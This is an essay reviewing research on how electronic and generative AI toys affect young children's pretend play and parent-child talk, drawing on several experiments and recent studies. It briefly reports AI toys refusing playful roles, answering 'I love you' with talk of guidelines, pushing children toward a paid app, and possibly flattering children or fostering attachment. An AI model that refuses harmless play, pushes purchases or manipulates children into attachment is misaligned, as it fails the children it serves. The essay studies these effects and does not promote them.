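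Once a child knows roughly how a new talking toy will respond, she either puts it away or treats it as an ordinary doll. Either way, its electronics can't teach her much or replace much of her own imagining. If a toy interferes with pretending or teaches for only ten days, it does little harm or good over a whole childhood. The commercial collapse of earlier electronic toys is weak support for this view, because companies also failed for reasons unrelated to how children played.

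The argument assumes that a short period of use leaves no lasting habit. Diane Levin expected that it would, and a two-week loan of one toy could not test whether she was right. A child who tires of Arthur might also get another toy, such as a Furby, so that she always has something new to play with.

Generative toys raise a harder problem for the argument because they have no fixed set of replies to use up. But the children lost interest in Arthur before they had exhausted its repertoire, and some families never discovered functions such as the alarm clock. Arthur's kind of talk seems to have bored the children, and more of it might not have helped.

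How long a generative toy holds a child's interest may therefore depend on why Arthur was dull. Perhaps it was the toy's manner. A child can learn that Gabbo is always cheerful and often suggests games, and she can tire of this even if it never repeats a sentence. Or perhaps Arthur was dull because it could not respond to anything she said. If she mentions a dragon in the garden, a generative toy can ask what color it is. Plowman and Luckin's remark about an illusion of reciprocity makes the second explanation more likely. If that explanation is right, Curio's toys may hold children's interest for longer, and boredom is less likely to protect children.

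If a generative toy stays interesting, a child may take longer to start playing with it the way some children played with Arthur when they made it a bed. For at least some of them, tiring of Arthur's talk and pretending with the toy in silence went together. A child who still enjoys what Gabbo says in the third month has less reason to switch it off. She may pretend a lot while talking with it, but that would be a different kind of play, in which the toy still talks in its own voice.

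Toy makers could help show how quickly interest fades. Their toys send each remark to a server, so a company could compare how many minutes each family used its toy in the first week and in the twelfth. These figures would not show whether anyone was pretending, or what a child did with the toy switched off.

### The games nobody saw

Observers are also more likely to notice inventive play than its absence. A researcher who sees a boy put Arthur to bed can film it, describe it and quote his mother. If another boy squeezes Arthur's toe when he would have invented a shipwreck with a plain toy aardvark, the researcher can't observe the shipwreck game he would have played. A report on the two boys would contain one example of a child bending a toy to his own play and no example of the opposite, even if the toy had reduced pretending on balance. Players' own accounts, which Sutton-Smith used,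 have the same weakness because people can remember only the games they played.

The view can also be hard to disprove, because a child who follows a toy's suggestions can be said to have chosen to, and one who ignores them can be said to have bent the toy to her own purposes. To test the claim, researchers need to know what the makers intended and then measure how often children depart from it. *Designing Play* takes this approach with Avakai, a set of wooden dolls with interactive electronics but no screen, comparing young children's play with the designers' intentions. This comparison can identify unplanned uses, but it can't show how the same children would have played with wooden dolls that had no electronics.

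*Imagination, Playfulness, and Creativity in Children's Play with Different Toys* (Møller, 2015) reports on a four-month experimental study of preschoolers playing with construction toys and toys for acting out social scenes. Children who went beyond their starting scenario often became more playful. Møller argues that toys, imagination and the setting all influence how children do this, which does not imply that they can do it equally well with any toy. The study also did not test whether a toy that talks back makes it harder.

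Some research has found that a toy's responses affect how children play. In *A systematic review of physical-digital play technology and developmentally relevant child behaviour*, Torres, Ulrich and colleagues identified 31 articles on play that combines physical objects with digital technology, and judged 17 good enough to include in their synthesis. They concluded that such play encouraged collaboration, problem solving, decision-making, physical activity and tracking one's own progress, and they traced these behaviors to particular ways the technology responded. None of these behaviors is pretend play, and encouraging a behavior during a session is not the same as improving a skill. But if interactive features can lead children to solve problems together, they can probably sometimes distract children from a story too.

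### Weeks of evidence and a question about months

The skeptics' view has carried over to generative toys. Emily Goodacre, who leads the University of Cambridge's research on them, said when the project began that children are "incredible at finding ways to play in almost any given situation," according to the university's *New project aims to understand how AI smart toys affect disadvantage* (2025). She expected some surprising patterns of play, and children have since taunted AI toys, which their makers probably didn't plan. But she was cautious about what children's inventiveness implied. She said that researchers still knew very little about how children interact with the toys, and the project set out to look for both benefits and risks.

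Evidence from months of use at home is scarce. Plowman and Luckin's project lasted a year and a half, but each family had the toys for only about two weeks. Møller's study ran for four months but didn't use conversational toys. Goldstein describes a study in which Doris Bergen, a psychologist at Miami University in Ohio, and her colleagues watched 26 infants and their parents over six sessions with a toy full of electronic features, but infants that young have barely begun to pretend.

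Bergen wanted to follow children for longer, but she told the Association for Psychological Science that she had "looked in vain" for a foundation or agency to fund a longitudinal study of technology-enhanced toys. Fisher-Price gave her a small grant to study one of its product lines. Sponsors' interest in research on toys and play had grown in the 1970s and 1980s and then declined, so money was short when Furby, AIBO and Arthur were on sale.

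To test the skeptics' view, a study could give some children a talking toy and others the same toy without its electronics, then follow both groups for several months. It would have to record play while the toy was silent or put away, because the skeptics' best evidence would be a child who spends the afternoon pretending to be a dog and leaves Gabbo unused. It would also need to include three- and four-year-olds, and to record the children's play again once the toy was no longer new.

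## Do toys that do more leave children pretending and talking less?

Nobody appears to have run such an experiment over several months, but psychologists have made shorter comparisons since about 1970. Some watched how children pretended with more and less realistic toys. Others recorded what parents and small children said to each other while playing with toys that sang and flashed, and with toys that didn't. In *What the Research Says*, from NAEYC, an American association for early-childhood teachers, the education professor Jeffrey Trawick-Smith says that about 90 percent of American preschoolers' play involves a toy, yet few studies have looked at the effects of individual toys.

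### A horse, a cup and a shell

In 1975 the psychologist Greta Fein published an experiment in which children of about two had to give a toy horse a drink. With a realistic horse and a cup, 93 percent did so. Only 33 percent did when Fein replaced the horse with a vaguer animal shape and the cup with a clamshell. When she replaced just one of the two, the results fell in between.

The realistic toys made the task easier because they left less to imagine. A toddler with a toy cup has to imagine only the water and the horse's thirst. With a shell, she must also remember that it stands for a cup, and Vygotsky thought that a young child could not keep a pretend meaning in mind without a suitable object to represent it. So a toy that leaves less to imagine can start a game that would not have happened otherwise. Critics of smart toys seldom mention this.

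But the adult came up with the idea of giving the horse a drink. Fein measured whether toddlers could carry out a pretense an adult had shown them, and they might have done something quite different if she had left them alone with the shell.

Carr's thesis, *The Role of Plaything Structure in the Prompting of Imaginative Behaviour*, describes how young children at first use familiar objects in the usual ways, and later draw on more remote ideas and their own past experience. A five-year-old no longer needs a realistic cup to drink imaginary tea, because she can use a shell, a shoe or her bare hand. But the cup still suggests a tea party, while the shell might have become a boat. On this reasoning, the realism that helps a toddler begin to pretend could narrow what an older child pretends about.

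### Rag dolls and Barbie dolls

Mary Ann Pulaski tested the effect on older children in *Play as a Function of Toy Structure and Fantasy Predisposition* (1970). She watched 64 children from well-off families, aged about five to seven, play with two sets of toys. One set could be used in many ways and included blocks, rag dolls and plain cloth for dressing up. The other included Barbie and G.I. Joe dolls with outfits for particular roles. The children acted out a greater variety of themes with the simpler toys.

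The type of toy made little difference on Pulaski's other measures of imaginative play. She had also assessed how inclined each child was to fantasy, and the more inclined children played more imaginatively with either set of toys. By five or six, a child's habits may matter more than their toys. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the dolls' plain faces, because some of the variety may have come from the blocks and cloth, which a child can make into almost anything.

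Vonnie McLoyd's 1983 experiment included younger children from much poorer families. She watched 36 preschoolers, about three and a half or five years old, play in groups of three with realistic toys and with simple materials such as boxes and pipe cleaners. The realistic toys led the younger children to pretend more on their own but did not have this effect on the five-year-olds. Because children in a group copy one another, the experiment provided closer to 12 independent observations than 36.

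Realistic detail can also keep a game going. Robinson and Jackson (1985), in *The Effects of Varying Structure within a Prototypical Play Object*, had 36 middle-class preschoolers play alone with miniature metal cars, some highly detailed and some much plainer. The detailed cars sustained pretend play better, and the children were less distracted. Robinson and Jackson pointed out that this contradicted common claims about simple toys. But they varied the detail within only one kind of toy, and a plain car is still obviously a car, so a child can't pretend it is something else, such as a hospital patient, much more easily than she can with a detailed one.

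These results can all be right, because Pulaski counted the different themes in children's play, while the others measured how much children pretended or for how long. A boy who drives the same detailed fire engine to the same fire for half an hour would score well on persistence and badly on variety. The experiments suggest that a realistic toy may lead an older child to pretend about fewer things, but they don't show that it makes a four-year-old pretend less.

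None of these toys talked. A G.I. Joe's uniform suggests a battle, but a child who wants him to be a baker can ignore it. A voice is harder to ignore because it can interrupt the child's pretending.

### A rescue hero with a voice

The most direct test of how a toy's voice affects play is Doris Bergen's 2004 study of preschoolers playing with Rescue Heroes, Fisher-Price action figures that came in talking and nontalking versions. Bergen wanted to know whether computer chips in toys reduce or add to creativity in play, and whether children play differently with ordinary toys afterward.

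Children acted out similar rescues with talking and non-talking figures, though those with talking figures also repeated the recorded phrases and sounds. This is some evidence against critics' claim that a talking toy replaces the child's own story. A recorded phrase about a fire gives the figure a voice and a little character, but the child still has to decide who is trapped and how to get them out.

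But the silent figures also came equipped for rescues, so children who played with them had much the same theme to follow. The result might have been different if Bergen had compared the talking figures with a much less suggestive silent toy, such as a rag doll. The study also could not show what happens when a toy replies to what a child says, because the figures' phrases were fixed.

Another experiment found that sound increased pretending. In *Sound effects*, 34 pairs of children aged three to five played with a farm set or a doctor set, with or without sound, for 15 minutes at a time. The researcher recorded how much of the time they spent in different kinds of play. Children did more dramatic play, which includes acting out roles, when the toys made sounds. This was true of both boys and girls, and of both three-year-olds and five-year-olds, though the increase was larger for girls than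 for boys. The five-year-olds also did more group play and less building with sound.

The results varied with age and sex, and some were only marginally significant. With so many comparisons, a few could have arisen by chance. Still, a moo could plausibly help. It gives two children something to respond to at the same moment, and one of them can decide that the cow is hungry or has seen a wolf. The toy makes one of the animal's noises for the children but leaves them free to choose what happens next.

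Kahn and colleagues found that children animated a robot dog far less than a stuffed one. The robot dog could move by itself, whereas a Rescue Hero with a voice chip still needed a child to carry it to the fire. The more of the four contributions a toy takes over, the less we can infer about it from a figure with a few recorded lines.

### Mothers and toddlers with electronic toys

Researchers have found more consistent effects on talk between parents and children. Wooldridge and Shapka (2012), in *Playing with technology*, filmed 25 mothers at home with toddlers aged 16 to 24 months. Each pair played for about ten minutes with each of two roughly matched sets of toys, one electronic and one ordinary, and half began with the electronic set. The ordinary set had a board book, a shape sorter and a plastic farm, while the electronic one had a talking book, a shape sorter that lit up and named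 shapes, and safari toys with lights and music.

Two people scored the films with a checklist of parents' behavior. *Mother-toddler playtime is more interactive and educational with old-fashioned toys* (Jarrett, 2012) reports that the mothers were less responsive with the electronic toys and taught less, for example by naming fewer things or expanding less often on a child's words. They were also slightly less encouraging, but their warmth did not change.

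Wooldridge and Shapka thought the noise interrupted or discouraged conversation. They also noticed that the mothers tended to use the electronic toys as the makers intended, but used the ordinary ones more creatively and started more make-believe with them. Less talk from the mother can therefore mean less pretending, because a toddler often depends on an adult to begin a game. If the mother presses the button for the lion's roar instead of making the lion ask for lunch, the toddler may miss a pretend game that she could not yet have started herself.

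The mothers were highly educated and may have had more to say about a plain farm set than most parents would. The people scoring the films could see and hear which toys were in use, so any belief that electronic toys are bad could have affected the scores they gave.

Jennifer Zosh and colleagues (2015) recorded parents and two-year-olds playing with either a traditional shape sorter or an electronic one, for about seven minutes on average, and transcribed everything the parents and the toy said. Brookings' *Don't let the toys do the talking*, an account by members of the research team, reports that parents talked just as much with the electronic version but used less spatial language, such as "around," "on top of" and "square." This remained true after the researchers accounted for the spatial words the toy spoke.

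The result matters because children who know more spatial words tend to do better at mathematics, although the researchers didn't follow these children to see how they did in mathematics later. Each pair used only one of the two sorters, so the researchers couldn't compare how the same parent talked with each, and some parents may talk about shapes more than others.

### Counting words in 26 homes

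Sosa (2016), in *Association of the type of toy used during play with the quantity*, avoided this problem by giving every family electronic toys, traditional toys such as rubber blocks, and books. PsyPost's *How does type of toy affect quantity, quality of language in infant playtime* lists the electronic toys as a baby laptop, a talking farm and a baby cell phone. The 26 babies were 10 to 16 months old. Over three days, each family played with each set for two 15-minute sessions, according to New America's *When It Comes to Infant Language Development, Not All Toys Are Created Equal*.

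Sosa counted the words parents spoke per minute, and also the content-specific words, which were words from the three categories the toys and books covered, such as animals and colors. Each session lasted 15 minutes, so multiplying her averages by 15 gives the totals for a session.

| What parents said | Electronic toys | Traditional toys | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per minute | 39.6 | 55.6 | 66.9 |
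| Words in 15 minutes | 594 | 833 | 1,003 |
| Content-specific words per minute | 1.9 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Content-specific words in 15 minutes | 28 | 61 | 104 |
| Content-specific words per 1,000 words | 48 | 74 | 104 |

In a session with electronic toys, a baby heard about 240 fewer words from a parent than with traditional toys, a drop of 29 percent. Content-specific words fell by more than half, a larger drop than for words overall, so the electronic toys also affected what parents talked about. One likely reason is that when a toy farm says "cow," a parent has less reason to say it. Sosa did not count the toys' own words, so a baby might have heard "cow" just as often, but from the toy.

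Parents and babies also took fewer conversational turns with the electronic toys than with either of the other sets, averaging 1.64 a minute. Parents responded less often to the babies' sounds, too.

The experiment gives good evidence that parents talk less when a toy talks, but much weaker evidence that babies vocalize less. The babies vocalized 2.9 times a minute with electronic toys and 3.9 times with books, a significant difference, but Sosa reported no significant difference between electronic and traditional toys.

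Books also had an advantage unrelated to electronics, because they contain words for a parent to read aloud. Comparing electronic toys with traditional toys is therefore a better way to see what a voice chip does.

The importance of the lost words is harder to judge. A baby who plays with a parent and an electronic toy for half an hour a day, instead of a traditional toy, would hear about 480 fewer words, out of the thousands that most babies hear daily. Nobody tested whether these babies knew fewer words a year later. Sosa concluded that play with electronic toys should be discouraged to promote early language. This may be sensible, since the alternative has no downside, but six short sessions are not enough evidence for it.

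### The same count in Georgia

A recent replication got very similar numbers. *A Comparison of Parent Language Quantity and Quality Across Play Conditions* (Statham, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Georgia, analyzed recordings of ten parents with babies who were 13 months old on average. The electronic toys were again a farm, a phone and a laptop, and Statham added a set of silent toys for pretending, including a tea set, a dump truck and small cars. Statham transcribed the middle five minutes of each session.

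| Parents' words per minute | Sosa, 26 pairs | Statham, 10 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 66.9 | 62.7 |
| Traditional toys | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| Tea set, truck and cars | Not tested | 42.8 |
| Electronic toys | 39.6 | 37.3 |

Surprisingly, parents said significantly less with silent pretend toys, such as a tea set, than with blocks and puzzles. The difference between the pretend and electronic toys was not significant, though with only ten families, Statham could easily have missed a moderate one. But if parents talk almost as little with a silent tea set as with a singing farm, a low word count does not by itself show that a toy's voice made them talk less.

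Statham attributes this result to the babies being too young for the tea set. A parent can name the colors of blocks for a 13-month-old, but the baby can't do much when invited to pour imaginary tea. Statham may also have undervalued pretending by leaving out singing and noises such as "vroom vroom" when she sorted parents' remarks by purpose. Those sounds make up a fair part of what adults do with a toy car.

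Statham found that 43 percent of parents' remarks with books labeled or described something, compared with 26 percent for traditional toys, 20 percent for pretend toys and 13 percent for electronic toys. The only significant differences were between books and pretend toys and between books and electronic toys. She studied ten families, and nine of the ten parents had a university degree. The families came from a larger replication by Jennifer Brown, with 30 pairs, which found significant differences in parents' words and in conversational turns but none in how often the babies vocalized.

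*Context Shapes (Proto)Conversations in the First Year of Life* (2025) compared babies and caregivers sharing a book, playing with toys the babies could handle, and shaking rattles. At the oldest of the four ages studied, babies responded to their caregivers' speech less often during toy play than with either the book or the rattles. This suggests that noise alone isn't the problem, since rattles are noisy too. But a rattle makes noise only when someone shakes it, so a parent can easily talk between shakes.

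A toy that reduces talk can still hold a baby's attention. Illinois Tech's *New paper examines how toy type impact the quality and quantity* describes a study by psychologist Jennifer Miller in which infants vocalized more with traditional toys but attended to electronic ones for longer. A parent who sees a baby watching a flashing electronic one could reasonably think it was the better toy.

### When the child can talk

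Babies of 13 months say few words, so a toy can't reduce their speech by much. Venker and Johnson (2022), in *Electronic Toys Decrease the Quantity and Lexical Diversity of Spoken Language*, studied children aged two to five, who can both talk and pretend. Half of the 28 children were autistic and half were developing typically. Each child played with a parent in a laboratory for ten minutes with electronic toys and, on another day, for ten minutes with non-electronic versions of the same toys. The toys included a barn with animals, a puzzle and a dog on a string.

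| What children said per minute | Ordinary toys | Electronic toys | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utterances, typically developing children | 7.74 | 5.29 | 32% |
| Different words, typically developing children | 9.66 | 7.27 | 25% |
| Utterances, autistic children | 3.05 | 2.21 | 28% |
| Different words, autistic children | 2.90 | 2.06 | 29% |

All four differences were significant. One autistic child made about 100 utterances with the ordinary toys and about 40 with the electronic ones. Venker and Johnson noticed that the toys' talking and singing often interrupted the children and gave them little chance to speak. An earlier study by their research group found that parents also talked less with electronic toys, so the children were not talking less because they were listening to their mothers.

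Venker and Johnson's study is the best evidence that a toy with a voice can reduce a child's own speech, but it did not measure pretending. A child may imagine a storm while quietly walking a cow into the barn, or say "Open it" eight times without pretending. The study also used one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the expected direction and make it easier to reach significance. Under the stricter two-tailed test, the results for typically developing children would have stayed significant, but those for autistic children would have been borderline.

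Venker and Johnson cite an exception to the general finding that electronic toys reduce parents' talk and responsiveness: a 2018 study by Jihyun Sung that compared a traditional stuffed toy with an animated digital one. The exception matters because an animated stuffed toy resembles Gabbo much more than a singing shape sorter does.

### How much of the critics' case survives

The experiments mainly test the critics' second premise, that a toy which supplies the voice and story leaves the child making up less, and they only partly support it. In Pulaski's study, older children acted out fewer themes with the more detailed toys, and in Wooldridge and Shapka's, mothers started less make-believe with electronic ones. But realistic toys helped the youngest children pretend, the talking Rescue Heroes made little difference to children's stories, and farm animals that made noises increased dramatic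 play. The premise is too broad, because a toy can look realistic or make sounds without reducing what a child invents. The effect may depend on the child's age and on whether the toy supplies the story.

None of these experiments tested the first premise, that children benefit from pretending. Lillard and colleagues had left the question open for language and storytelling, and a 2025 controlled experiment adds some support. In *Using PlayWorld to Promote Narrative Development*, one group of preschoolers played pretend freely and another acted out a children's book with adults. Both groups later told better-structured stories than children who had no play sessions. But part of the gap arose because the scores of the children without sessions fell significantly, which is odd at an age when storytelling normally improves. Those children also missed the company and attention that came with the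 sessions, so pretending may not explain the whole difference.

The third premise, that nothing else in the child's life makes up for the loss, is still a guess. A researcher who records a family for seven or fifteen minutes can't tell whether the parent talks more at bath time to compensate, or whether the child later goes back to her blocks.

The critics have stronger evidence for a different complaint, that electronic toys reduce talk between children and adults. Researchers in several places have found this with children from 10 months to five years old. Brookings also used a ratio, recommending play that is "90 percent parent-child and 10 percent toy." This counts the parent and child together, while the older slogan counted the child alone. The change is reasonable for toddlers, who need help to pretend, but it makes no allowance for a five-year-old who wants to play without her mother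 in the room.

### From fixed sounds to conversation

The toys in these experiments made the same sounds whatever anyone said. A talking farm can talk over a child and can't respond to a remark about a wolf. A generative toy usually speaks after the child does and often asks a question, so a child might well say more with Gabbo than with a silent bear. If researchers repeated Venker and Johnson's experiment with a generative toy and counted every utterance, they could find that children talked more with that toy.

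Studies of toys like Gabbo would need to record whom the child was talking to. Suppose a boy makes eight remarks a minute to his mother when they play with a plain bear, and ten when they play with Gabbo, seven of them to the toy. He talks more in total, but his remarks to his mother fall from eight a minute to three. She may also speak less than she would with a singing toy farm. She can talk over the farm, but she might keep quiet for Gabbo because its microphone picks up her voice too.

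Some evidence suggests that conversational turns matter more for children's language than the number of words they hear. *Your Child's New Toy Talks Back. Here's What the Research Says*, an article from the American clinic Child and Family Development, describes a 2018 study in which Rachel Romeo and colleagues recorded 36 children aged four to six at home, then scanned their brains as they listened to stories. Children who took more conversational turns with adults had higher verbal scores and more activity in Broca's area, a part of the brain involved in language. The number of words adults spoke around them did not predict either. The study was small and could not show that the turns caused the differences.

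The children in Romeo's study took turns with people, who can see what a child is pointing at and can usually tell when they have misunderstood. A generative toy can take turns all afternoon, which a singing farm can't, so a toymaker could use Romeo's result in an advertisement. But nobody knows yet whether turns with a machine have the same effect, and that is the clinic's answer to parents who hope a talking toy will help a quiet toddler.

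Lauren Girouard, a researcher at Harvard and the University of Michigan, told PBS News' *Helpful or harmful?* (2026) that children can learn information from technology by preschool age. A four-year-old may well learn from a toy that whales breathe air, even if talking with it doesn't improve her conversation. *Designing an AI-Responsive Early Childhood Curriculum* (October 2026) describes an earlier review of 29 studies of generative AI, which found that the reported benefits consistently depended on an adult taking an active part. This is consistent with the experiments on simpler toys, in which much of the loss came from parents doing less.

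The researchers in those experiments asked parents to play, so a parent was always present. At home, a family might buy a talking toy so that a child has something to do alone, in which case there is no conversation for it to interrupt. Findings about parents' words don't show how the toy would affect a child who would otherwise have played by herself.

The findings on toy structure apply even less well to generative toys. A plastic horse has a fixed shape and a Rescue Hero has fixed lines, but a generative toy can change its character when the child asks. In principle, it could switch from playing a patient to playing a pirate within minutes, more convincingly than any G.I. Joe could, so it might narrow an older child's themes less than a much simpler doll would. Unlike a shell, it could also refuse a role the child gives it.

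### What pediatricians advise

Pediatricians' organizations have advised families about generative toys without waiting for experiments. The Canadian Paediatric Society's page for parents, *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, states that children under five should not be exposed to AI toys because they need face-to-face interaction with people who care about them. The society's *Are AI toys safe for young children?* adds that the best toys encourage activity or imaginative play, or help with motor skills. Child and Family Development notes that the society has no formal position statement on AI toys, so this is advice to families and not the result of a full review.

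The society also reports that many pediatricians are seeing more delays in language and social development and fear AI toys could make this worse. The toys are too new to have caused much of the existing rise. The fear is plausible if children talk with a toy when they would otherwise have talked with an adult, but for generative toys this is still a prediction.

The American Academy of Pediatrics (2026) published a new policy in January on children's digital lives, which covers interactive assistants along with phones, games and television. The academy observes that companies design most platforms to increase engagement and profit instead of supporting children's development. Its page for parents, *Are AI chatbots safe for kids?*, mentions teddy bears that run on chatbots and warns that chatbots may tell children false, violent or highly sexual things. These objections concern what a toy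 might say and why a company might want a child to keep listening. Sosa objected to the talking farm because it led parents to talk less, and a chatbot could have the same effect even if it said nothing inappropriate.

The strictest advice comes from a warning published by Fairplay, in which 78 organizations and 80 experts strongly advised families not to buy AI toys. Researchers who have measured the effects of simpler electronic toys are sometimes less strict about those toys. Venker and Johnson think that telling parents to avoid them completely is neither necessary nor realistic, since many children love them and a funny noise can make a parent and child laugh together. They suggest that parents of autistic children offer such toys in a limited and purposeful way, with professional advice.

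Child and Family Development similarly recommends treating generative toys as one toy among many and keeping them where adults can hear the conversation. A family that followed the Canadian advice instead would keep Gabbo out of the house until the child turned five, after the usual peak of pretend play.

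## Can a generative toy join a child's pretend play?

Parents deciding whether to buy a three-year-old a toy like Gabbo have very little research to guide them. The two most detailed studies of children playing with generative toys, from the University of Cambridge and the University of Washington, involved only 22 children in total. In both, the toys often failed to play along when a child began to pretend. In a third study, children wrote characters for their own toys, and a language model sometimes played those characters well.

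### Fourteen children and Gabbo

Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson of Cambridge filmed 14 children at London children's centers as the children met Gabbo, their first generative toy. The project focused on highly disadvantaged areas. According to the University of Cambridge, the researchers then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the conversation along. They kept the study small to look closely at the play.

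*A super-duper awesome pet*, a paper on the sessions, reports that the children were three to five years old, that pretending was important to them, and that they wanted to include other people in their play. Gabbo did badly at pretending and at including other people.

Gabbo told one child that it did not sleep and another that it could not open an imaginary present. Matthew Wilcox, the father of a four-year-old, quotes the second reply in The Spectator: "I can't see the present. I don't have any eyes." Both replies were true, but people who pretend together agree to treat something false as true during the game, and Wilcox complains that Gabbo broke that agreement. A silent toy bear can't accept a present either, but a child can pretend it is delighted because it never contradicts them.

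Games with several players went wrong partly because Gabbo sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's. If a mother plays the doctor and her son plays the patient, a toy that can't tell their voices apart may treat them as one person playing both roles. Several children in the study became visibly frustrated when Gabbo seemed not to be listening.

Gabbo's reply to the five-year-old who said "I love you" was the strangest. The toy reminded the child about guidelines and ended with "Let me know how you would like to proceed," which even an imaginative five-year-old would struggle to make part of a game.

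The children hugged and kissed Gabbo anyway, and one suggested playing hide-and-seek with it. Gabbo can't walk or see, so this child either misunderstood the toy or was already pretending. Goodacre said such reactions might simply reflect children's vivid imaginations, but she also saw the potential for an unhealthy relationship. One early-years practitioner worried about children loving a toy that "they think loves them back, but doesn't."

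The practitioners took part in a separate strand of the project, through a survey, focus groups and a workshop. *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?* reports that they could imagine generative toys helping with language and communication but thought friendship was the wrong role for them. Their hopes for language are about what such toys might eventually do, since nobody in the project measured whether Gabbo taught children any words. The practitioners also worried that any benefits would reach only families who could afford the toys. In the survey, 69 percent said the sector needed more guidance.

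Play with a generative toy can go better than this at home. Brookings' *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* describes two children, aged five and six, who named an AI toy Gremmy and tied a bow around its ear. They tucked it into a doll bed beside their stuffed animals and went back to it throughout the day. Days later, one of them mentioned something Gremmy had taught her. The children came up with the name, the bow and the bedtime, much as they might have with any soft toy.

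The same toy also interrupted their play. When its battery ran down, it told the children to find a charger, and the five-year-old began searching the house without asking an adult. Children can finish their game before feeding a toy that pretends to be hungry, but they can't keep talking to one with a flat battery.

### From birthdays to insults

The eight children in the Washington study, aged six to eleven, played with Curio's Gabbo, Grem and Grok in two sessions in October 2025. Dangol and colleagues put them in groups of two or three, with one toy per group, and let them play for part of each 45-minute activity. Adults offered ideas, such as asking the toy for a story, only when children were stuck. The researchers analyzed about 262 minutes of video and the toys' records of the conversations.

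The children began by asking the toys questions they might ask a new classmate. Joon (the children's names are pseudonyms) asked for Grok's birthday and was told August 28. When a toy said its favorite number was seven, three children squealed and Ivy hugged it. Ivy was later disappointed that Gabbo had no phone number, because she wanted it to be able to talk to them at any time.

Joon would have had to invent a birthday for a silent toy rocket, but Grok told him when its birthday was. When Grok mentioned celebrating with the other toys, he asked for their birthdays too. The toy supplied its own character, and the children's role was to learn about it.

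The toys did little to help when children tried to change that character. Children asked one toy to "get mad," as a parent might, and whether they could put it in timeout. It replied that it was there to chat and have fun. Grem was slightly more flexible. When Ivy asked whether it liked swimming in the dump, it said it couldn't swim but would love to swim at a beautiful beach if it could. It also called her Nina, the name of another girl in the group.

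Other attempts failed because the toys lost track of the conversation. Nina asked Grem for a story and later told it to continue, but it went silent or asked what she would like to do that day. She shook it, asked if it was awake, and finally decided, "Yeah, this thing does not work." When children asked for music, a toy sometimes told them to use Curio's phone app, which Joon and his partner Malik called advertising.

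Even stopping a toy was difficult. The adults had taught the children to end a conversation by saying "go to sleep," but Elias said "go to bed," and the toy kept offering him things to do. He later complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times." "Go to sleep" is also an awkward command for a plush toy because a child pretending to put her animals to bed may switch one off by accident, though that would fit the game better than a toy saying it never sleeps.

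The children kept trying for a while, repeating themselves, speaking louder, banging on a toy's head and being polite. Elias and his partner Owen told Grok, "Stop. You're arrested," but it went on talking. They eventually noticed that it kept offering something funny, so they asked for jokes and got one about rocket school.

Some children also tested how much the toys knew. Joon asked for "5.2 sixtillion to the power of 5" and cheered when the toy didn't understand. Logan found correct answers more troubling, saying "it's weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12."

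The children then moved on to insults. Elias told Grok that he was smarter, and the toy agreed that he was really smart. He then said he was in college while Grok was in pre-K, and corrected the toy each time it tried to make the conversation more cheerful. Others called the toys ugly or dumb, and Ivy joked about throwing one in the ocean. When Joon said he wanted to kill Grok, the toy misheard him and talked about rocks.

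Dangol and colleagues think the taunting escalated because it had no consequences. The toys answered insults with friendliness or apologies, whereas another child would have objected or walked away. This is plausible, but the researchers had no toy that objected to compare them with. Children may also have been frustrated, or showing off to one another. Plain toys get rough treatment too. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, preschoolers mistreated a stuffed dog nearly five times as often as a robot one.

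Much of the taunting was also pretend play. Elias gave Grok an age and a school, and he and Owen had already tried to arrest it. Logan cast his toy as a villain, and when it denied being evil, he asked, "Is that what an evil person would say?" The toy answered, "You got me there," briefly playing the part he had given it. These children made up most of the story themselves, by working against the character Curio had given the toy.

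The children also completed comic strips about AI toys that stopped at an uncertain moment. In one, a toy has forgotten a child's friends and asks for a paid subscription to improve its memory. Sofia accepted the explanation but questioned whether she needed to pay $4.99 a month. When a toy revealed a secret, Elias drew himself putting it in the trash, while Ivy wanted an apology and left the toy alone in the playroom. The researchers chose the problems in advance, so the comics show how children might handle trouble with a toy, but not how much trouble they expected.

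These eight children had more practice than most at critiquing technology, because they belonged to KidsTeam UW, a group that regularly helps adults design it. The researchers also asked what they disliked as well as what they liked. The children were older than the age at which pretend play usually peaks. In UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026), Dangol warns that such toys may flatter children excessively or "manipulate the kids into attachment." The sessions contain plenty of flattery but much less evidence of attachment, since several children ended up wanting to get rid of the toys.

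### When the child writes the character

The third study let children make design choices that Curio had made in advance. During a two-week summer-school workshop, Xiao and colleagues had 76 children aged seven to nine choose a familiar toy and design an AI version of it. Their software, ToyTalk, is unrelated to the company of the same name that built Hello Barbie's conversations. It runs on a website, where a child sees a photograph of her toy and types or speaks to it, while the physical toy stays silent.

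Stuffed animals were the most common choice, but children also brought vehicles, dolls, a guitar and a tennis ball. Of the 71 children whose designs the researchers could analyze, 29 gave the toy a helping job such as cleaning or homework, and 16 wanted it mainly for play or adventure. Two-thirds described it with words such as "kind" and "happy," and they rarely mentioned intelligence. More than half ruled out rudeness, in contrast to how the Washington children talked to Grok. The worksheets included word banks, though, and teachers were in the room, which may have influenced the answers.

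The researchers collected 2,539 messages from 68 of the children and classed about 61 percent as tests of the character.

| What the child was testing | Share of tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who the toy is | 33% | "What's your favorite food?" |
| What it knows | 32% | "What is the largest dinosaur?" |
| What it can do | 21% | "Can you eat fried worms?" |
| What it remembers | 9% | "What's my name?" |
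| How it feels about the child | 4% | "Do you trust me?" |

Some of these tests turned into shared pretending. One child had given a toy shark a job at the Krusty Krab, the restaurant in the SpongeBob cartoons. When the child asked what it was doing, the shark said it was at work with Mr. Krabs. The child ordered a burger, but the shark told a joke about one instead. When the child asked where Mr. Krabs was, the shark said he was probably in his office counting his treasure. The child then asked whether the shark was off work yet.

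Another child asked a toy Lamborghini what would happen if something fell on it. The car said its shiny golden body would get a tiny scratch but it could still speed away. When the child moved the accident to the windshield, the car said it might have trouble seeing the road. Both answers treated the accident as real within the game.

In these exchanges the child provided the character and led most of the play, while the model supplied the voice and some details of the story. Children also kept adding to their characters as they talked. One named a toy Stitch Hawaii McCauley over several messages and told it that it had a sister called Angel. Of the 68 children, 27 announced such facts as part of their tests. A child does much the same with a silent bear, except that here she has to check whether the toy's replies fit what she has decided.

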